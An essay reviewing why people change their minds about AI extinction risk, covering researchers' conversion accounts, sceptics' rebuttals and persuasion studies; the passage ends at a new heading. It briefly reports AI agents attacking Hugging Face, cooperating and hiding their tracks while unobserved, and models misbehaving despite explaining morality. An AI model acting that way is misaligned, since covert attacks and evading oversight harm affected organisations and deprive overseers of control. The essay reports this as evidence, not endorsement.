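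Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio changed their minds in 2023, after trying the new chatbots. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks, the technology behind modern AI. Hinton had believed that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and that artificial networks would improve by becoming more like brains. He then noticed that the largest language models held far more facts than any person, though they had perhaps one trillion connections and a human brain has about 100 trillion. He concluded that the machines might have a better way of learning than brains do. Thousands of identical copies of a model could also each train on different data and pool the results. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger.

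Bengio had known the arguments for years without being greatly troubled by them. He had heard them from students and read *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book on AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. After ChatGPT, he decided it might take only five to twenty years.

In an August 2023 blog post, Bengio tried to explain why he had taken so long to become alarmed about AI. He suspected that he had ignored the risks because he wanted to feel good about his life's work, and that other AI researchers were doing the same. He has also spoken about fearing for his grandson's future. His account suggests that people can know an argument without acting on it until the danger seems close. If so, people who are unmoved by a warning may still act on it years later, and a survey taken the week they heard it would miss this.

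### Five recurring reasons

The reasons in these seven accounts mostly fall into five types.

| Reason | Who gives it | Whom it can move |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise at what AI can do | Joy, Hinton, Bengio, Bregman | People who thought powerful AI was impossible or far off |
| Failure of trusted sceptics | Bregman | Sceptics |
| Misbehaviour by AI | Borretti | Mainly enthusiasts |
| Political and economic reasoning | Joy, Fukuyama, Borretti | Enthusiasts, and sceptics who accept that AI will take over important work |
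| Family or moral feeling | Joy, Bengio | Either |

AI's new abilities do little to alarm committed enthusiasts, who expected them and may find them encouraging. Hinton and Bengio were enthusiastic about AI research but doubted that it would advance quickly, and the chatbots removed that doubt.

Evidence that AI models misbehave unsettles enthusiasts more than sceptics, because it undermines enthusiasts' belief that people will stay in control. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls himself a technology optimist, meaning that he thinks AGI is possible, powerful and perhaps near. But in *Import AI 431*, Clark (2025) says he is afraid, partly because Anthropic's latest model sometimes behaved as if it knew that it was a tool. In *Why I'm Scared About AI*, the programmer Jeff Kaufman, writing as jefftk (2026), discusses an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The damage frightened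 him less than the fact that the models had cooperated and tried to hide their tracks, and that nobody at OpenAI was watching closely enough to notice. A sceptic could see the same attack as another case of badly made software.

Some critics think an enthusiast who becomes alarmed has hardly changed. West Coast Stat Views' *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026) describes the quarrel between optimists and doomsters as sectarian. On this view, techno-optimists care mainly that change will be big and soon, and less about whether it will be wonderful or catastrophic. This fairly describes what Yudkowsky kept from his youth. But he stopped believing that the change would be wonderful, so he went from trying to build superintelligence to trying to stop it.

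Family and moral feeling work differently from the other four reasons. Having a grandson, for example, can change how much a given probability of catastrophe matters to someone and whether they act on it, but it doesn't make the catastrophe more likely.

Two cases don't fit the table. Yudkowsky's reasoning about goals was neither political nor a response to anything AI had done. *How A Techno-Optimist Became A Grave Skeptic*, an opinion piece republished by QOSHE in January 2026, traces its author's doubts to the Covid years. He used to compare fears about AI with old panics about railways and bicycles, which faded as societies adapted, but the pandemic shook his confidence in that pattern. Events unrelated to AI can therefore change people's views of it.

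### People who were not persuaded

A useful comparison with Borretti is Carl Franzen, a technology journalist who has believed in the power of science and technology all his life and has been a fan of generative AI since he first tried ChatGPT in 2022. Franzen published *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) in September 2026, two weeks after Borretti's essay. He went through that month's alarming news, including Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace, and was not persuaded that extinction was a serious prospect.

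His two main reasons are that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that if one attacked anyway, people could fight back with many tools, including other AI systems of similar power.

Franzen's first reason closely resembles the belief that Yudkowsky abandoned more than twenty years ago. Borretti's observation that models can already explain morality eloquently and still misbehave also counts against it. The second reason is better because it requires only that some powerful systems remain on humanity's side, but it would fail if the misbehaviour came from a training method that all of them shared.

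Franzen admits that social media and smartphones have turned out worse than he expected, and he is worried about people using AI to oppress and kill one another. In *Who Owns the Machines?* (2026), the software engineer Ian Duncan also thinks the danger comes from how people use AI. He is very worried about cheap AI-powered hacking of fragile infrastructure, and about a few companies using fear of AI to shut everyone else out of the technology.

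Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised AI companies for years, has a different objection. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that superintelligence will presumably exist one day and that people at the leading companies sincerely fear it. But he has never seen a convincing account of how even a hostile superintelligence would kill *everyone*. He considers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best attempt, but finds it weak on this point. His objection applies only to extinction, not to lesser catastrophes such as an AI killing one person in ten.

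The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the idea of superintelligence itself. He expressed doubts about AI doom in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and in September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) but stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". He first argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, so intelligence isn't a single quantity that engineers can keep increasing. Such a system, he says, can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

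Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that his argument depends only on the fact that each generation of AI is more intelligent than the last. He adds that Pinker doubted further progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and was wrong each time. He also points out that models that are better at translation tend to be better at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training, as one would expect if general intelligence existed.

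This record is a serious problem for Pinker's expectations about AI progress. It is less of a problem for his point about experiments, because even a brilliant AI might have to wait weeks for a cell culture to grow. Such delays would slow a dangerous AI down but wouldn't make it safe.

In November, Pinker (2026) returned to the dispute with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, and kept his position. Alexander has estimated the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls such numbers "moods with decimal points", as quoted by Robbins (2026) in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. Her piece is a parody, but she fairly observes that both men consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it.

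Failed predictions persuaded Bregman to worry about AI, but they had little effect on some of the people who made them. Bregman had taken his scepticism from others and could give it up without losing much. Pinker had published his under his own name, and he also had reasons for it that didn't depend on any forecast.

Other optimists kept the argument from history that Borretti came to doubt. Schlott (2026) argued in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a November commentary on the website of the libertarian Cato Institute, that technology has made lives better in the past and that history remains a helpful guide.

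### How far to trust the accounts

Dates can sometimes show that a person's account of changing their mind is incomplete. Bregman warned about existential risks from AI in his last Reith Lecture, which the BBC recorded and the Canadian radio programme Ideas broadcast in January in *Why AI needs limits so humans can flourish* (2026). That was months before the mathematics papers and the METR investigation that feature prominently in his November essay, so those events may have deepened his alarm but can't have started it. Similarly, You On AI Field Guide dates Fukuyama's reversal to June 2025, so the incidents of summer 2026 can't explain it.

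Borretti's account does better on this test. He had written essays on the political consequences of AI as his views developed, so he didn't have to rely on memory alone. He also says he changed his mind about control slowly, as small observations accumulated, which is perhaps more believable because it is less dramatic than a sudden revelation.

Writers may also benefit from the story they tell. A dramatic conversion attracts readers, and in his essay Bregman asks them to subscribe. But motives don't determine whether a danger is real. Hamilton Nolan makes this point in *Minimum Standards for Taking AI Seriously* about Amodei, whose company used Nolan's book to train its models without his consent. Nolan is angry about that but treats the question of what to fear from AI as separate.

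All seven are men who have made their living from computers, research or books. None gives losing his own job to AI as a reason, and most had followed arguments about technology for years before changing their minds. Their reasons may do little to explain why a nurse or a driver has become uneasy about AI since 2021.

Some people who are alarmed about AI were never optimists, so they have no change of mind to write about. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) points out that the heads of AI companies who now warn of catastrophe were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before they worked on AI.

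To find people who saw the same evidence and carried on as before, one can pick a group first and then see what its members did. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson took part in an email debate about GPT-3, an early language model. He recalls that Pinker, Marcus, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter were generally more struck by its blunders than by its abilities. In 2023 Hofstadter told an interviewer that AI's progress had overturned his beliefs and that he now found it terrifying. Pinker and Marcus were still arguing against extinction scenarios in 2026. Of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, Hinton and Bengio became alarmed, while Yann LeCun, who knew the technology just as well, continued to dismiss the danger.

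## Do arguments about extinction change minds?

Arguments about extinction change minds, but usually only a little. After reading or hearing the case that AI could wipe out humanity, people tend to rate the danger higher than they did before, or higher than people who never saw the case. The average increase ranges from about one percentage point in some studies to about eight in others. In the two studies that counted how many participants changed their answer, more than six in ten gave the same answer before and after.

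Borretti, Bregman and the other writers who described becoming alarmed had mostly gone looking for arguments. Researchers have given arguments to people who had only signed up for a paid survey and, in one case, to the audience of a public lecture.

### Headlines and articles

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the largest experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific between February and June 2024. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, they randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about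 harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' reading differed in content but not in quality of writing.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, their ratings were 0.28 points higher than the control group's in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third, or 7% and 6% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale, the difference was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range, and it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of hypotheses they were testing.

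The question asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, and Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that it mixed several judgements together. Someone who becomes more convinced that AI could kill everyone may still be confident that it won't.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI does now. If it does, people who read the extinction headlines should have cared less about present harms than the control group did. In the first experiment, they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms, by 0.18 points out of five. The second experiment gave the best evidence for distraction. Readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was not quite significant after the correction, and it disappeared in the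 larger third experiment. Participants also considered present harms much more likely than extinction, whichever headlines they had read.

So extinction headlines don't seem to make individual readers care less about deepfakes or biased algorithms. But the charge is partly about institutions. Newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, and an experiment on readers can't show how either would divide it among these issues.

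Johanna, then a master's student at Oxford, tested whether it matters if an article about AI risk is frightening or hopeful. For her dissertation, she randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three explained that future AI systems might cause a catastrophe, because bad actors misused them or because people lost control of them. The frightening article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

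The frightening article raised people's assessment of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed one. Of the people who read the frightening article, 9% rated the risk "extremely high" (7 on a scale from 1 to 7), compared with 2% of the control group. Readers of the frightening article were also a third as likely as the control group to choose 1.

The most frightening message was not clearly the best at winning support for policies. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one had the highest average, but the differences among the three were not significant, although an automatically generated summary of the study on the Effective Altruism Forum presented the hopeful article's lead as a finding. The frightening article did best at winning support for a six-month pause in AI development. Readers of the frightening and hopeful articles were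 somewhat more likely than the control group to intend to read or talk about the subject, which suggests that evoking either fear or hope encourages more engagement than evoking neither.

Johanna thinks the hopeful article persuaded readers on regulation because it was more credible and made regulation seem likely to work. That is plausible but less certain than the comparison between groups, because the experiment controlled which article people read but not how it made them feel. The experiment also used only one article of each kind, so an apparent effect of fear might come from some other feature of the text. Johanna warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

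### When people also read the counterarguments

People who hear that AI could escape human control will eventually hear someone like Pinker or LeCun reply that it won't. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* gives some idea of how much such replies matter. Katja Grace and Nathan Young, who had been writing up arguments for AI risk, polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 in the main round. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one argument, rated how compelling it was, and then estimated the chance again.

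In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points, which is small compared with the average estimate of 24%. The split between rises and falls could also be due to chance. Roughly 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, and if each had chosen a direction by tossing a coin, a gap that wide would occur about one time in fifteen.

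One of the eleven texts was a decoy. Grace and Young introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling. It came third from last at raising their estimates, so two genuine arguments did worse. People's ratings of an argument are evidently a poor guide to whether it has persuaded them. One participant rated an argument four out of five and then cut an estimate from 26% to zero.

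The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as people using catastrophic tools or events moving too fast. Arguments that portrayed AI as a rival species did less well, and the argument from expert opinion ranked last. A reader of the results suggested that the experts may have sounded reassuring, because the text gave 5% as an example of the probability they assign to extinction and many participants had started with a higher figure. The ranking is weak evidence, because dividing 500 people among eleven texts leaves only about 45 for each.

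In some of the smaller rounds, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw these, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. A split this uneven would occur by chance only about one time in eighty. But the group was small, and Grace and Young did not assign people at random to see the counterarguments, which appeared only in some rounds. Their poll, which they call "small and scrappy", is therefore weak evidence of how large the effect of counterarguments is, though the result is a good reason to run a proper experiment.

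The same reader suggested adding a reply to each counterargument to see whether the estimates would rise again. If they did, people might just be agreeing with whichever side they heard last.

### Before and after the news

Studies that showed people real news coverage found larger increases. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity's survival, ran ten surveys of 50 people each in December 2022. American and Dutch participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read an article or watched a video about the danger, and then estimated again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles, and women changed their estimates more than men did.

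The group repeated the exercise with 350 Americans in April 2023. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* (x-risk means existential risk) compares seven articles and videos, each shown to 50 people. All seven raised the average estimate. An article by Yudkowsky in Time raised it the most, by 11 points, while another Time article and one from Fox News raised it by only about 4 points. Participants also rated their concern about the danger from 0 to 10, and the average rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

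The Observatory concludes that trusted outlets are more persuasive. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN or Time, while under two-thirds had some trust in Fox News, whose items raised concern the least. But the Fox video increased people's estimates of the chance of extinction about as much as The Economist did, and one of the two Time articles was among the weakest items. The items also had different authors, lengths and arguments, so it is hard to tell how much the outlet mattered.

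In both studies, the Observatory also asked people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction. It counted them as more aware if they added AI afterwards or moved it up the list. In the first study, 40% did so on average. This is a generous test, because a person who has just watched a news segment about AI and extinction will naturally think of AI when asked the same question again, whether or not the segment was convincing.

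The estimates are harder to dismiss, but neither study had a control group that read about something else. Some of the increase may have come from participants answering the same question twice in a few minutes, with an obvious hint in between about what the researchers expected.

Reading about extinction doesn't always make people more concerned about AI, however. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a survey of 403 Americans that the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. Participants rated their general concern about AI before and after reading descriptions of 16 possible dangers. One description warned that a superintelligence going wrong "could mean the end of all life on earth". General concern didn't increase, and superintelligence came 13th when participants rated the 16 dangers.

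Participants could have told the researchers that the reading had worried them, but on average they didn't. So demand effects can't be assumed to explain every rise in a before-and-after study. However, this study didn't test whether an argument raises people's estimate of the risk of extinction, and 55% of participants were already highly concerned about AI's effects on society.

### An hour at Harvard

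On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised common counterarguments, such as the claim that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

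*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 attendees who completed anonymous surveys before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, assuming that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference. A high answer was therefore not a prediction of what would happen if governments stepped in. Attendees chose from seven probability ranges, from under 5% to above 95%.

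The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change. Kestin and Soares represented each range by its midpoint, so the median can only jump from one midpoint to the next, and a few people crossing the 60% line may be enough to move it.

How much people moved depended on how much they said they had previously heard about the arguments.

| Previous familiarity | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change |
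|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 points |

The bottom row includes the one attendee who had heard nothing about the arguments before. Among the 15 who had heard a little, nine moved up and nobody moved down, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The contrast with the experts is much less certain, because the 20% of experts who moved down were only two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments. That may be right, but those two people could have had other reasons.

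Attendees also became more confident in their estimates, especially those who had heard only a little about the subject before. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But a fluent lecture may well leave an audience feeling better informed even if it is wrong.

The event clearly affected the newcomers, but we can't tell from the study how much of the effect came from the arguments. There was no comparison group that took the survey twice without hearing Soares, or with a lecture on another subject in between. The researchers were also the speaker and the moderator, and everyone in the room knew which answer the speaker hoped for. The survey was anonymous, which makes that pressure easier to resist but doesn't remove it.

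The audience had also chosen to attend an event about a book that predicts human extinction. Their median estimate before the talk was 50%, compared with 11% among the Americans AI Impacts polled. The two questions differed, but hardly enough to explain the gap. Newcomers who choose to hear Soares speak are probably easier to persuade than those who would not. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left early because they were unimpressed, the results overstate how persuasive the talk was.

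Another problem is that attendees answered the familiarity question only after the event. Someone whose view had just changed a great deal might decide in hindsight that they had known very little beforehand. This would make newcomers seem easier to persuade than they were.

High starting estimates also limit the result. Anyone who arrived with an estimate above 95% could only keep it or lower it. This ceiling matters even more for the question on whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, because 73% of attendees strongly agreed before Soares spoke. That share rose to 85%, but only the other 27% could have moved up. Ceilings could also make experts seem harder to persuade, if more of them started near the top. Kestin and Soares found no significant link between familiarity and starting estimates, which counts against this explanation, but a group of ten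 experts is too small to rule it out.

### Why the results differ so much

| Study | Participants | Material | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 | Five headlines | Control group | +0.25 to +0.28 on a five-point scale of AI's capability |
| Johanna | 1,200 | One article | Control group | 9% rated the risk "extremely high" after the frightening article, against 2% |
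| AI Impacts, main round | 500 | One argument | Own earlier answer | +1.3 points |
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2022 | 500 | One article or video | Own earlier answer | +6.8 points |
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2023 | 350 | One article or video | Own earlier answer | +4 to +11 points |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 | An event of about an hour | Own earlier answer | +6.4 points |

Length of exposure only partly explains these differences. A whole article or video seems to move people more than a single argument, and in the Observatory's studies longer articles tended to raise awareness in more people. But an hour at Harvard raised the average estimate by no more than a single news item had.

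Participants' familiarity with the arguments may explain why. Of the 89 people in the Harvard study, 71% had heard a moderate amount or a great deal about the arguments, and those who had heard a great deal hardly changed their views. Among those who had heard only a little, the average rise was 12 points, nearly double the increase in the Observatory's first study. Participants in that study answered in December 2022, when ChatGPT was a few weeks old and the idea of extinction from AI was new to many of them. The same video might have less effect today on people who have heard the warning many times.

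Whether people hear one side or both also matters, and the order may too. The Observatory's participants saw only a warning before answering. In AI Impacts' poll, participants who saw counterarguments read them last, with no rebuttal. At Harvard, Kestin presented the counterarguments and Soares could respond. If the side that speaks last has an advantage, the counterarguments at Harvard were likely to reduce concern less than those in AI Impacts' poll. Most people encounter warnings about AI in a public dispute where both sides keep responding, so a one-sided survey probably overstates how much the warnings will change their minds.

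Part of the difference comes from the way people give their answers. Grace and Young had some participants type a number, others use a slider and a third group choose from buttons with ranges. People with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. People with buttons gave much lower estimates. Young's explanation is that the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made a low answer seem respectable. The Harvard survey had one option below 5% and put "roughly a coin flip" in the middle of its seven choices. The median attendee chose that option before the talk, so the answer options may partly explain the high initial estimate.

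Finally, Hoes and Gilardi compared separate groups, so their participants had no earlier answer to adjust, whereas people in the before-and-after studies could see exactly what was being tested. Hoes and Gilardi used the more rigorous design and found modest effects, but their material was also the least substantial, so demand effects can't be assumed to explain the whole difference. Apart from the response format, which Grace and Young varied within their own poll, all these factors changed together from one study to the next, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

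### The objections an argument has to meet

An argument may also fail because it answers an objection the listener never had. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety stated that preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. In a first poll, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans to explain their answers and sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. An explanation could contain more than one reason.

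The most common reason, given by 36%, was that other problems matter more. Younger people gave this reason more often than older people (43% versus 28%), and many respondents mentioned climate change. As one person put it, "It's not nuclear war bad." These respondents were objecting to how AI was ranked, and some of them might agree that it is dangerous. They would need a reason to think that AI belongs on the same list as nuclear war, which the one-sentence statement didn't include. More detail about how a superintelligence could kill everyone wouldn't answer their objection.

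A further 23% denied that AI would cause extinction, though several worried about other harms, such as governments using AI against their own people. Another 22% thought AI was not yet a threat. One complained that Siri couldn't even take dictation reliably. Most of this group apparently saw no need to explain why a future danger could wait, which puzzled Rethink Priorities. But Bengio set the arguments aside for much the same reason until 2023. Such a person needs evidence about timing, and developments in AI have provided a good deal of it since 2023.

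Smaller groups thought that people would always control AI (9%), pointed to its benefits (9%) or thought it couldn't do harm because it has no feelings or consciousness (5%). Only 3% dismissed the danger as science fiction, and two people objected that AI has no body. It is a factual mistake to believe that modern AI can do only what its programmers tell it to do, so this should be one of the easier objections to answer. However, Rethink Priorities cautions that people often form a view first and find reasons for it afterwards. Somebody who learns that AI isn't programmed line by line may move on to another objection.

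The sample was also young, with a median age of 30 among those who disagreed, and Rethink Priorities did not weight it to represent the country, so the results are better evidence of what the objections are than of how common they are.

### Conversations that answer back

In a conversation, unlike in an article, one can find out a person's objection and respond to it. Mikhail Samin built a chatbot to do this, inviting people to explain why they doubt that AI will kill everyone. *We automatically change people's minds on the AI threat* (Samin, 2025) offers far too little evidence for the claim in its title. It reports ratings from just 24 users, with no comparison group, and one person who rated the chatbot zero had already been convinced of the danger.

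Two large randomised experiments give a better idea of what conversation can do, though neither concerned extinction from AI. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, studied 14,779 British adults in September 2025 and March 2026. Most participants spent an average of seven minutes with a chatbot that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition, on causes such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and facial recognition. A control group talked to a chatbot about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

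The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Participants had to enter their name and email address to sign, which takes more commitment than answering a survey question. In the second experiment, the conversations also modestly raised support for the petitions, by 0.15 standard deviations.

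The chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies in their second experiment. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at producing signatures. It raised signatures by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for a chatbot free to combine all the strategies. Across the strategies, the two effects had no detectable correlation. But with only eight strategies and fairly small differences in signatures, a moderate correlation would have been easy to miss. The two effects also appeared mainly in different people, with opinions changing among those who hadn't supported the petition and extra signatures coming from those who already had.

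If warnings about AI work in the same way, the studies of extinction arguments have measured changes in belief but not in action, and campaigners care about both. An article that raises a sceptic's estimate of the risk from 5% to 12% may not lead that person to do anything, and a message may get worried people to write to their representatives without changing anyone's estimate. Nearly all these studies also paid people for their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle outside a survey is getting people to have the conversation at all.

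## Do concrete harms and incidents persuade more than talk of extinction?

When people have to choose between warnings about AI, they find those about jobs and children more compelling than those about extinction. It is much less clear that concrete warnings change what people think about catastrophe. A parent who starts to worry about chatbots may still think a machine takeover is nonsense. Real incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, might change such views because they are evidence about loss of control itself, but the tests of whether they persuade people are weak so far.

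### Jobs and children against extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, make the most direct case for emphasizing concrete harms. They want the public to demand AI regulation, and they argue that years of warnings about extinction have failed to bring this about. To find what might work better, they wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions each. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, so each person saw each message about three times. Respondents picked the most and the least compelling reason to act, for instance by signing a petition.

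Jobs had the highest average score, followed by children, and existential risk had the lowest. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the worst theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can sharply lower a theme's average. In the mental health theme, a message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality did very badly. Without it, respondents would have picked the theme as best about as often as worst. The messages about children all scored similarly, so their success probably depended less on lucky wording.

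This method shows only how messages compare. The lowest-ranked message might still persuade many people who read it alone, and the highest-ranked might persuade nobody. The study had no control group, and no one signed anything. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues also found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme people call most compelling may therefore not be the one that gets the most people to act.

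The claim that belief in extinction doesn't make AI a political priority has better support. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. 25% expected extinction but didn't name AI, which leaves only about 2% who did both. So roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction named AI, compared with one in eighteen of everyone else. Both fractions are approximate because of rounding, but most people who expect extinction clearly have other priorities.

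Concrete worries haven't made AI a priority for Americans yet either. In *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 79% of Americans were concerned that young people would find fewer jobs because of AI. AI ranked 29th in importance out of 39 issues, although it had risen more than any other issue over the past year.

### Why extinction might do badly

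Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. Reminders of death make people anxious, so they defend their existing beliefs and dismiss the message. People also underestimate exponential growth, which makes rapid improvement in AI feel unrealistic. Finally, people engage more readily with information they can relate to themselves, which is hard with an AI takeover because nobody has lived through one.

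Trippenbach and colleagues' survey ranks messages but doesn't test any of these explanations, and they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. A test might compare two extinction messages that differ only in how much they dwell on death.

Some of their own results don't fit the explanations well. If thoughts of death put people off, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have failed too, but they did better than messages about inequality. Trippenbach and colleagues also attribute the largest rise in public interest, measured by Google searches, to a story about a death, the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, after conversations with a chatbot. Personal relevance doesn't fully explain the results either. People aged 65 and over, most of whom no longer work, responded especially strongly to messages about jobs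 and children, and people without children ranked the children's theme second. These respondents may have been thinking of grandchildren or of other people.

Other surveys also suggest that people worry about AI mainly on behalf of others. Blue Rose Research found that 77% were concerned about AI eliminating entire industries, but only 56% about themselves or a relative losing a job to it in the next year. The one-year limit probably explains some of this gap. The Clearer Thinking survey had no such limit. *What concerns people about AI?*, the longer report on that survey by Travis M., found that 43% of participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, while only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves.

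Making a concrete harm seem closer doesn't necessarily make it more persuasive. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 US adults either to a control group or to read that experts expected AI to be able to replace many workers by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The nearer dates generally didn't raise worry about job loss or support for policies such as retraining and a universal basic income, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). The three warnings together did raise concern about unemployment. But UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss by itself, perhaps because readers found it more believable than the earlier ones.

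If that explanation is right, credibility may matter more than closeness. It could also explain why extinction ranks low without assuming that people think about death or doubling in some special way, since many people think extinction is unlikely. To be persuaded, they would need a reason to think that AI could escape human control.

### An incident in place of a warning

The research firm Engagious found such a reason while testing a script about AI risk in summer 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see how well each passage persuades them.

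In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script's argument was that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called the break-in the first publicly known case of AI agents planning and carrying out such an attack by themselves. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that the future dangers described in the script no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering.

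Other things changed between the rounds besides the story. The new script included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have disarmed some sceptics. Participants brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but Engagious records no hostility when they did. The script also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which participants hadn't found very compelling, with a claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. More details of the attack had also become public by then. Engagious names no sponsor, and it gives neither the number of participants nor their scores, so readers can't judge how large the effect was. Randomly assigning people to hear one of two scripts that differed only in the story would show how much difference the story makes.

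The attack may still have helped persuade people, since they could judge it for themselves, whereas accepting the executives' warnings required trusting people who profit from AI. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, which might also help explain why the share of Americans saying that AI was moving too fast didn't change over that summer.

In the first round, participants backed six regulatory proposals whether or not they worried about future dangers. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives accepted such specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general. Engagious also tested an optimistic script promising great advances in health, food production and the economy, but participants didn't believe many of its claims. A better script might have persuaded more of them, since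 Engagious itself considered many of the arguments weak.

### Imagining a danger in one's own life

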